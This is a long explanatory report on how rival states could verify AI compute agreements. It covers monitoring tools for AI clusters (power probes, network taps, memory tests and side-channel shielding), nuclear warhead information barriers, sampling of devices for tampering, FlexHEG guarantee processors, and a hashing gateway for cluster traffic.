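The original recording is the weak point because the program used part of it to set its alarm threshold. When training made up 5% of that part, the program missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on permitted work, so nothing would have looked wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recording and make sure that the host isn't training anything at the time. They could also test the monitor later with known training, but ordinary, undisguised training wouldn't be enough, because the program still caught more than 99% of it at the same 5%.

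These are good results, but the experiment was small. It used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-weight model has, and Kimpson did not test a host that adapts its disguise to the detector. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The program raised an alarm almost constantly when the chip did harmless work unrelated to AI, so a host that forgot to declare a routine job would have to explain the alarm to inspectors.

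The probe would worry a host more than a site meter would. It took about 200,000 readings a second, which at two bytes each is 35 gigabytes a day from a single chip. A month of those readings could hold a terabyte of smuggled model weights, and the host couldn't easily tell whether the small fluctuations in them were noise. Even a recording with no hidden data may reveal something about the model, because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, other researchers have worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. The host would want the raw readings to stay on site and only the alarms to be sent out.

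### Looking at the data itself

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between machines, including the instructions they send to the chips. Inspectors could compare the copy with the host's declaration. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on each chip's own connections would capture the most data, but those connections carry around a terabyte a second over proprietary links that manufacturers often package with the chip. Connections between servers are slower, at roughly 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to modify, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside a server. It would also fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

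Nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. A tap is also the most dangerous instrument in the table for the host, since weights and users' questions may pass through it. If the host encrypts this traffic, it has to share the keys with the measuring equipment or stop encrypting. Any acceptable tap would have to keep its raw data from the inspectors, which the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is designed to do.

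The memory test is simpler. Inspectors send enough random data into the cluster to fill most of its memory, then ask for it back. If all of it returns, the same memory can't have held a large undeclared model at that moment. Eight H200 chips in one server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so filling it over a connection of 100 gigabytes a second would take about 11 seconds. The test reveals little about the host, because what comes back is the inspectors' own data. But it can't rule out that a model was in memory a minute before or after, since the host could keep it on an undeclared disk in the meantime. The host would also have to let inspectors send data into its machines, which many operators would dislike more than letting some out.

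Chips with built-in reporting could make some of these instruments unnecessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations. But inspectors who used such reports would be relying on the host's chip.

### What existing equipment could do

Scher and Thiergart think the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used, and that access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. The method they find most promising for checking that a cluster isn't part of a large training run is to limit the connections between its chips, which requires no measurement of the work. The host would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but would be too slow for the groups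 to exchange the constant updates that joint training normally requires.

Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining cables and network equipment, and could leave cameras to watch for changes. They wouldn't need to see any code or weights. But the limit would also block some lawful work, such as handling video, and it might fail if developers found ways to train with less communication.

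Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more cautious about the present. They deliberately assumed bad conditions for inspectors: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and governments use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. On those assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not rules about what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would change this. States would install dedicated measuring hardware and set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the host's information without exposing it.

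The two assessments differ partly because they concern different rules. Slow cables can enforce a crude limit on the size of a training run, but they can't enforce a rule about what a model may do, because that requires a person or a trusted program to examine the model.

### Why a cluster is harder than a chemical plant

A mass balance may show that a stolen drum of chemicals is missing. This check doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy all of them and leave the original unchanged. The host might learn of the theft only if a rival's model turned out to be suspiciously similar.

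A power probe or network tap would also have to stay in place for months to be useful. During that time, a device rigged to leak information could do so slowly, and a dishonest host could wait for a good moment to interfere with the equipment.

Inspection equipment in AI clusters would also face stronger opponents. The OPCW is a small organisation, and most of the companies it inspects have no reason to attack its equipment. In an AI agreement between great powers, each side would have to expect attacks from the other's intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart assume that the host state has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Baker and colleagues add that the designer, manufacturer, operator and user of the host's chips could all be working together under government direction. Security engineers can usually trust at least one of these parties.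 Scher and Thiergart say the secrets the host could lose may be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

### Closing the unofficial ways out

Inspectors who tap every declared cable can still miss data that the host moves some other way. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and it can also send signals along its power supply. Security specialists call unintended paths like these side channels. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how inspectors could block them in an existing data centre. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group that also produced Scher and Thiergart's study. The paper is based on a three-week literature review, and nobody has yet built the system it proposes.

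The main idea is to tolerate a little leakage. Stopping every last bit would be extremely expensive, but a few thousand bits a second are useless for joint training. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to get out. The most that any channel can carry follows from a standard formula:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the number of bits per second, B is the bandwidth, and S/N is the ratio of signal strength to noise strength. Inspectors can weaken the signal with shielding and filters, and can add noise by transmitting it themselves. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies. An enclosure for a rack of AI chips would weaken them less because it needs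 openings for air, power and cables, so inspectors would have to add noise to compensate.

If time were short, MIRI would deal first with radio emissions from ordinary computer parts and signals in power lines, because a host could exploit both without hiding any special hardware. The defences are a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, metal sheets between the racks, noise transmitters and listening antennas inside the enclosure, and filters on the power cables. Inspectors could add protection against light, sound and signals in the cooling system later. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections would protect these defences, and inspectors would occasionally take a few machines apart to look for hidden parts.

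The equipment would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers build suitable power filters to order, largely by hand, and the mass-production price is hard to predict. Staff and teardowns would cost extra. Each teardown of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the study does not settle whether it would reliably expose the best-hidden parts.

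The study's optimism depends on the host being unwilling to risk getting caught even once. A host that expected to pass off a strange signal as a faulty component might take more chances. The enclosures also don't restrict communication between the chips inside them. Eight racks of the type in MIRI's example hold 576 chips, more than four times as many as the groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest. MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design.

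MIRI's limit on leakage is meant to stop the host from getting data past the inspectors. The same metal walls would also block a transmitter in the inspectors' equipment, but the host may need a stricter limit than the inspectors do. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a stolen model with a trillion weights would take about 50 years, but sending out a 300-kilobyte document explaining how the company trained it would take eight minutes.

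## Can two rivals trust the same electronic device?

Both sides would have to trust a power probe or network tap inside an AI cluster. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that treaties so far have counted missiles and bombers, but future ones may limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to establish that an object in a closed container is a real warhead. They could do so by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would also help them work out the design.

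Nuclear experts use "certification" for the owner's check that a device doesn't reveal sensitive information, and "authentication" for the inspectors' check that it works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify the results (Tolk, 2007, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*). The OPCW uses both words in other senses.

### A box that shows only red or green

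The usual solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the secret object, electronics in a closed box analyse the readings, and the inspectors see only the verdict, such as a green light for yes.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to permanently monitor plutonium from former weapons, even while some of it was still in classified shapes. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the three questions they settled on: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass. The device would measure gamma rays to answer the first two questions and neutrons to help answer the third. The prototype, AVNG, was a large box with a green or red light for each answer, and it shut itself down if anyone opened it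 in secure mode.

Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can ask often enough. If they could change the mass threshold between measurements, ten would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range. The plan was to specify one threshold for each facility.

The three parties had more trouble deciding who should supply the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the Americans or Russians would examine it using methods they wouldn't disclose, and the IAEA would then have to make sure they hadn't tampered with it. A host that rejected the box might not explain why, or might not give it back. The working group decided that all three should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could show this would work.

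American and Russian laboratories continued without the IAEA, and by 2010 they had demonstrated the AVNG to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. The demonstration succeeded in assuring the host, but the IAEA would still have had to do its own checks before relying on the device.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They practised inspections with invented countries and a pretend weapon. According to UK government slides (2012), the negotiators in the 2010 exercise agreed that the host would supply and operate the equipment, and in return the inspectors got random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

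The project also produced two information barriers, described in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). One detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and the other measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The designers used a simple 8-bit processor and published the software and circuit diagrams so that anyone could look for mistakes, but a published design doesn't establish that a particular device matches it.

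The UK government wants verification equipment to be "incapable of acquiring sensitive information". An information barrier can't literally meet this requirement, because it has to acquire the secret readings before it can hide them.

### Why testing isn't enough

Kütt and Glaser found that by 2019, after about thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near classified objects and whose results inspectors would trust with high confidence. Researchers had met each condition separately, but never both in one system. Inspectors might need to examine the device after the measurement, which is when the host has most reason to keep it from them.

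A more basic limitation of testing the device beforehand is that, according to Tolk, performance tests will not detect a "hidden switch", which makes equipment work correctly during tests but give altered results in use. The plant scale that detected reference weights would have had such a switch.

Tolk recommends several other precautions. Inspectors can buy parts anonymously, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to tamper with. They should also buy the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a processor can run) anonymously. They can compare the hardware with a trusted copy under X-rays or a microscope, and read all the source code. The host can test the device for radio signals, sounds and stray signals on cables. It also has to consider what the device's ordinary behaviour reveals. For example, a measurement that finishes quickly suggests a strong radiation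 source.

These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't prove that a device is clean. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) concludes that such proof for an electronic barrier is "exceedingly difficult" and may never be satisfactory. The problem remained in May 2026, when Kowitt, Moore and colleagues wrote in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that current inspection techniques can't confirm the absence of undeclared circuits in a chip with millions of transistors. The circuit details are far too small for ordinary X-ray imaging.

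### An Apple IIe and a board with no chips to program

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve this by running their detector on an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 in enough detail to draw its complete circuit, and have built a working copy from separate transistors.

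Besides being simple, the processor is old enough that sabotage seems unlikely. Someone in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that would defeat a warhead detector nobody had yet designed, and the flaw would have had to stay hidden ever since. The small memory also leaves little room for a concealed program. The detector's own software takes about 4,000 bytes.

The device compares an object's gamma rays with a stored template from a trusted reference object. Kütt and Glaser tested it on cobalt-60, then on the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 added. It clearly distinguished the two in 150 measurements of each, and each measurement took two to three minutes. The test used small laboratory sources, so it shows that the computer is powerful enough, but not that a nuclear-armed state would accept the device.

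Cheating is still possible. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so a chip that looks forty years old might be a recent copy with something added. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age. The prototype also stops after a fixed number of counts. Unless a finished version hid when it stopped, an inspector who timed it could estimate how strongly the object radiates. Tolk had described this leak 12 years earlier.

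Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed the computer. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, mainly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. A pulsed source sends neutrons through the object, and the slower ones arrive later. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, so the number arriving in a given time window shows how much of an isotope is present. The circuit blocks every signal outside the agreed window and displays the count on a row of lights. The full, sensitive signal passes through only 15 of the parts, so the host can concentrate on those.

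The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspectors use the same foil for the reference object and the candidate, so they can compare the two without knowing how much of the absorption comes from the object and how much from the foil. In the test, the ratio of counts in two windows was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was about six times the statistical uncertainty.

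Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part in the factory or during shipping. They also say they haven't worked out how many parts to test, or how to check the detector, the cables and the high-voltage supply. Their main result uses data from only the two days when the neutron source was stable.

Simple electronics would suit only some of the instruments that inspectors might want in an AI cluster. The Apple takes about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray and stores it as a single byte, so it can handle at most 20 kilobytes a second. A connection between AI servers carries roughly 100 gigabytes a second, five million times as much. Kimpson's current probe takes 200,000 readings a second, which would also be about ten times too fast for the Apple. But an electricity meter for a whole site could work with one reading a second, which a computer this simple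 could easily process. That makes the meter the easiest instrument to build from parts that people can check, and it is also the one that hosts already find easiest to accept.

### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in which the measuring device never holds secret readings. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads.

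Their detectors contain no electronics. Neutrons passing through make tiny droplets turn into visible bubbles, which people can count later from a photograph. An inspection would go like this:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to believe is genuine, perhaps one taken from a missile they picked. The host claims that the other warheads are identical to it.

2. The host prepares the detectors in private by exposing them to neutrons. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles, and the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 500 at one detector's position. The host gives that detector 700 bubbles in advance.

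3. The host presents one set of prepared detectors for each warhead, including the reference. The inspectors decide at random which set goes with which warhead.

4. Both sides monitor the neutron source while it irradiates the warheads. They then count the bubbles and check whether every detector has about 1,200.

If the warheads are genuine, the inspectors never see the 500 or the 700. They see the same number everywhere, as if there had been no warhead in the beam. The small random differences between detectors are also the same as those from an empty beam, so they reveal nothing.

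A cheating host could prepare detectors to match a fake, but it wouldn't know which warhead they would go with. Suppose that nine of ten objects are fakes and the host prepares nine sets to match. The one honest set has to end up with the real warhead, which happens one time in ten. If a mismatch escapes detection 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of getting away with it is:

1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 19%

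Repeating the test reduces this chance. The inspectors can also take some of the host's detectors home before the inspection to check that they respond as claimed.

In the experiment, Philippe and colleagues could distinguish objects that differed significantly from the reference, and measuring an identical object revealed nothing about its shape or material. They used only seven detectors and simple arrangements of blocks, so a real warhead would be a much harder test. The host's secrets are also protected only if it follows the rules. If it presents a fake, the uneven bubble counts reveal something about how the fake differs from the reference, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

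The method is hard to apply to an AI cluster because it establishes whether two objects are the same, while inspectors would usually want to know what a computation did. There may also be no trusted reference cluster for comparison. The principle of disguising the secret before it reaches an instrument that both sides have to trust still applies.

### Taking some devices apart

One side can supply many supposedly identical devices, and the other can choose some at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. The examination may destroy them, but if they are clean, the remaining ones probably are too, so neither side has to examine the device it will use.

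If there are N devices, of which d are doctored, and the examiners open k, their chance of opening at least one doctored device is:

1 − C(N − d, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Suppose five of 100 devices have been doctored and examiners open ten at random. The chance that they miss all five is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58%, so they catch the cheat about 42% of the time. If only one device has been doctored, the chance of catching it is 10%.

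| Doctored devices among 100 | Caught if 10 are opened | Caught if 50 are opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 97% |
| 20 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Random selection works well against a cheat who needs many doctored devices, but poorly if a single device is enough. In an AI cluster, this would tend to favour the inspectors. A host that wanted to hide a large training run would probably have to falsify readings from many chips, but a spy might need only one doctored device to steal the model weights. The host would have to open 95 out of 100 devices to have a 95% chance of finding a single doctored one.

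In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) suggest that the inspectors bring n copies of an instrument. The host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use those two interchangeably. If the inspectors doctored two copies, the chance that neither is taken apart is 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], which is about 2% for ten copies.

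Kowitt and colleagues present this figure as a limit on the chance of any undetected substitution, but it applies only when the cheat has doctored two copies. A single doctored copy escapes detection with probability 2/n, or 20% for ten copies. If one is enough to leak a secret, the host needs 200 copies to reduce the risk to 1%. That many copies might be reasonable for a cheap circuit board, but much less so for a network device that costs thousands of dollars.

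Tolk notes that the random selection must happen before the device measures anything secret, presumably because the host can't let a device that may contain secrets leave for someone else's laboratory. Both sides must also make sure nobody swaps the remaining devices, so the method still depends on seals.

The formula assumes that the examiners always recognise a doctored device when they open it. If they recognise it only half the time, their chance of catching the five falls from 42% to about 23%. This could be a serious problem for modern chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes the most conclusive examinations as slow, expensive and often destructive, because specialists have to remove the chip's package and inspect its layers.

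Chip designers may make this easier. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware hacker, has designed a modern chip that users can compare with its published design without destroying it. It was due to appear in the electronic badges for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, according to Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale*. If the method is reliable enough for arms control, the two sides could check every device instead of a sample. But a treaty inspector's equipment is a much more tempting target than a conference badge, so people with a state's resources would need to test the method.

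### Chips that report on themselves

Modern security chips take a different approach. Instead of making the electronics simple enough for people to inspect, the manufacturer builds in a way for the chip to identify its own software. This is called remote attestation, and it usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

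2. When the device starts up, the chip calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it is loading.

3. The inspectors send a random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number together with the fingerprint. The random number stops the host from replaying an old answer.

4. The inspectors check the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against that of the program both sides approved.

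The cluster doesn't have to be online, despite the word "remote." Inspectors could carry out the exchange on site or pass the messages through a declared link.

Attestation would be much better than the airport check of an inspector's laptop, because doctored software wouldn't have the secret key needed to sign a false fingerprint. But the approved program may itself contain a hidden function, and a sensor can still send it false readings. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls its signing keys can produce a certificate for a fake chip. That would be awkward in an agreement between the United States and China if the chips came from an American or Chinese company.

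Companies often combine attestation with confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a program and encrypts its data in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. It appeals to cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. In an inspection, a chip like this could run an agreed program on the host's secret records and release only the result.

A modern secure chip running an agreed program would be an information barrier. People can read the program, but they can't confirm that the chip does only what its designer claims, a problem that nuclear researchers have spent decades trying to avoid. The host would also have the chip in its own building, and people with physical access to secure chips can sometimes break their protections.

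### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

The most detailed proposal for making AI chips trustworthy to rival states is Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components. A guarantee processor monitors an AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor against tampering.

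In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip, for example in place of the network card. Inspectors wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's reports of its work, because the guarantee processor would read the data directly. The processor they had to check would also be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, and its design would be published. The rules could be changed later, but only with the approval of everyone the agreement specified.

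Petrie and Aarne distinguish between tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if the host wants to avoid being caught. A tamper-responsive one can permanently disable the chip before an intruder gets to the keys. Inspectors would need a tamper-responsive one if they expected the host to break the agreement openly, because the risk of being caught would no longer deter it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the IAEA, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic.

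That argument is strongest for the inspectors. If they find a broken enclosure, they can treat earlier readings as suspect and demand an explanation. The argument is weaker for the host, because discovering a leak of its model weights doesn't undo it.

The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), considers how rivals could come to trust one design. They could review an existing design together, with its makers justifying each choice. Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial products would be secure enough, since chip companies are in a hurry and usually plan for weaker attackers. The rivals could also create a new design together, as the Trilateral Initiative intended. This would make it harder to slip in a subtle weakness, because each country's engineers could ask why a choice was better than the alternatives.

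If the blocs couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device could require the two outputs to match. A doctored processor then couldn't approve a forbidden training run or add stolen data to the output without causing a mismatch. Two nested enclosures could protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the protection might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

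This is a clever way around the lack of trust, but it wouldn't stop a doctored processor from leaking data by radio or through its power supply. Aarne and Petrie would also have the device lock down after a mismatch, so either bloc could shut down expensive chips by making its own processor return a wrong result. The agreement would need a way to work out whose processor was at fault.

The timetable looks optimistic. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that new AI chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to displace older chips in advanced AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, that would mean the end of 2028 at the earliest. Adding the components to existing chips would be faster, but a host could also separate them from the chips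 more easily.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip metering, including FlexHEG-style designs, as still needing research and development, and notes that nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow down the data passing through it. Its estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years to spread widely, comes from earlier work led by Aarne, so it isn't independent support for the FlexHEG timetable.

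### Whether several imperfect checks are enough

A good design protects neither side if the factory makes a chip that differs from it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined attacks on chips from design through manufacture, and the known defences. They found that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral authorities in an industry that shares little information.

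This counts against any claim that an enclosure, an attestation or an X-ray could settle whether a device can be trusted. It is a weaker objection to FlexHEG as a whole, because Aarne and Petrie also rely on several layers of safeguards. They propose watching the factories, keeping representatives of each bloc on site, sending chips to randomly chosen testing laboratories, and shipping them in tamper-evident packaging. They would also examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If someone had doctored 1,000 devices, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If only one device had been doctored, the chance would be 0.1%.

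The main disagreement is over how independently the layers can fail. Suppose that three checks each have a 60% chance of catching a doctored batch. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. But if one government can influence the factory, the testing laboratory and the shipping company, it may defeat all three checks with the same operation, and the risk could be closer to 40%. Representatives from rival blocs would help keep the checks independent, provided that each bloc has specialists who know what to look for. Neutral authorities could help smaller states that have no such specialists, but the authorities would need access to factories whose owners guard their methods closely.

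Ilhan and colleagues think shared checks could make cooperation possible even between geopolitical competitors. That seems plausible for rules about large training runs, where a cheat would have to get many doctored chips past every layer of checks. It is much less convincing for protecting model weights, since extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Designs that don't require both sides to trust the same chip, such as the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, are therefore clearly attractive to a host with valuable weights to protect.

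## Measuring network traffic without a chip that both sides trust

Each side could bring its own chips and watch everything that the other side's chips send out, so they wouldn't need a chip that both trust. Naci Cankaya and four colleagues apply this idea to network traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026). All data entering or leaving an AI cluster would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", and the inspectors would receive only short fingerprints of that data.

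The gateway measures outgoing traffic rather than what the chips do. This approach relies on secret work being of little use to a host that can't get the results out of the building. If the host has to account for everything that leaves as the product of declared work, it can't easily include the results of anything else. Cankaya and colleagues have in mind clusters that answer questions from outside users, so most of the outgoing traffic would be a model's answers.

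### Committing to data without showing it

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, here 256 bits (32 bytes). The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Designers of hash functions also try to ensure that nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, or find other data with the same hash.

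A host that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to a record without showing it. If the inspectors ask about that record a month later, the host has to produce exactly the data it sent, because an edited version wouldn't match the hash.

Hashes protect predictable data poorly, because the inspectors could hash every likely answer and look for a match. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model's vocabulary has about 200,000 of them. If the gateway hashed one token at a time, a table of 200,000 hashes would reveal every answer. Longer pieces are harder to guess. Assuming that about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip trying 200 trillion hashes a second for a month could guess any piece shorter than about seven tokens. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or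 hashing 100 packets together.

Ten tokens looks like too few, because the inspectors could use a language model to guess them. If the model narrowed each token down to ten candidates, there would be only ten billion combinations, and the same chip could try them all in less than a thousandth of a second. Any timestamps in the hashed data would make this harder, because the inspectors would have to guess those too, but hashing 100 packets together still seems much safer.

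### A packet's way through the gateway

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a payload, such as part of an answer, and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. The gateway would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it could read the payloads. A large cluster would probably need several gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

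An outgoing packet would go through these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the two sides generate a supply of random numbers in a joint coin flip.

2. A component called the warden rewrites the parts of the headers that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers and the number from which a connection starts counting. A host could hide a message in these choices. The warden replaces them with the joint random numbers and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of its changes so that it can reverse them in the replies, and the connection still works.

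3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

4. The inspectors' own processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets. It sees everything in them, which makes it the most dangerous part of the gateway for the host.

5. The hashes, and nothing else, leave for the inspectors on a separate optical fibre. On the way they pass through a timing device that the host controls. This device releases them on its own schedule, so the inspectors' processor can't send a message by varying the gaps between hashes.

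Incoming packets are also rewritten and hashed, though the order can differ. The hash processor doesn't send the time with each hash, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could hide data. Instead, each side records when the hash arrives.

### Tossing a coin with a rival

If the host picked the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, since encrypted data looks just like random numbers. The inspectors could send out the host's secrets the same way if they picked the numbers. A fixed rule for choosing the numbers would prevent both, but outsiders could then predict them and hijack connections.

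So each side's device picks a number in secret and commits to it, for example by sending the other side a hash. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the commitments, and combine them bit by bit. The result is 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. If the host picked 0110 and the inspectors picked 1011, the result is 1101. (Real numbers would be much longer, since anyone could guess a four-bit number from its hash.)

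If at least one side picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other side does. Both sides must commit to their numbers before either reveals its own, because a side that saw the other's number before picking could produce any result it liked.

A side could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the other's. But the devices would generate the numbers in bulk, well before the warden needed them, and the warden would have to use them in order. A refusal would be obvious and would probably gain that side little. Both sides could also check the warden's output against the list of agreed numbers.

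### Glass that both sides can examine

The two sides watch each other's devices through optical splitters. A splitter divides the light in one fibre between two others, and the simplest kind is made of glass fibres melted together. It has no memory or logic, so nobody can program it to pass a test and then work differently. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI also published in June 2026, suggests that either side could examine a splitter under a microscope or, if that weren't enough, swap one out without warning and take it to a laboratory.

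A splitter on the fibre to the inspectors gives the host a copy of every bit they receive. The host computes hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the hashes sent to the inspectors. It has to do this because stolen data disguised as a hash looks just like a real hash. At the highest traffic that Cankaya and colleagues assume for 100,000 chips, with one hash for every 100 packets, the hashes would total 64 megabytes a second. If the host didn't check them, this link could leak a terabyte of model weights in a little over four hours.

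A copy also reveals a leak only after it has happened, and a single false hash could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The host would therefore want its timing device to hold each hash until the comparison was complete.

Light can also carry information that an ordinary receiver ignores, for example in slight changes of wavelength. In Cankaya's version, the host's device turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, so that only the ones and zeros remain. A second splitter after the host's device returns a copy to the inspectors' processor, which compares it with what it sent to check that the host hasn't altered the hashes.

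| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number devices | Each side relies on its own | Each side commits to its numbers before seeing the other's |
| Warden | Mainly the inspectors, to remove the host's hidden messages | The host compares the rewritten headers with the agreed random numbers, as the inspectors can too |
| Hash processor | Inspectors | The host recomputes the hashes |
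| Timing device for the hashes | Host | The inspectors' processor compares the hashes before and after |
| Optical splitters | Both sides | Either side can examine them |

Both sides need to trust only the splitters and a few similar optical parts. Kowitt and colleagues also made the shared parts of their neutron detector simple enough to examine, but they had to give up speed and complexity. This design keeps the fast, complex processors, and each side monitors the other's.

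One drawback of splitters is that each branch gets only part of the light. Cankaya lists as an open question whether splitters would work reliably on the fastest links inside AI clusters, which send 53 to 112 billion light signals a second.

### The records behind the hashes

The host has to keep the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires, along with a record of which answers each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model gives an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspectors challenge that hash, the host has to submit both questions and both answers to a closed facility, where trusted equipment checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

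The two sides would have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. With one hash per packet, the inspectors would store an enormous number of hashes, but each challenge would take little work to check. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, checking one challenge would mean re-running a month of computing.

Storing the traffic seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second, and that each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the host would pay about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate leaves out the servers, electricity and spare copies that the drives would need. But they are deliberately pessimistic about the packaging, most of which the host could compress or reconstruct.

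A year of users' conversations would also tempt thieves, and keeping them might break the company's privacy promises to its customers.

### How many records to check

The host commits to all its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will pick, so it can't prepare only those. By the same formula as for missing chips, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a host that has misreported 0.1% of its records:

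1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

| Random challenges | If 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
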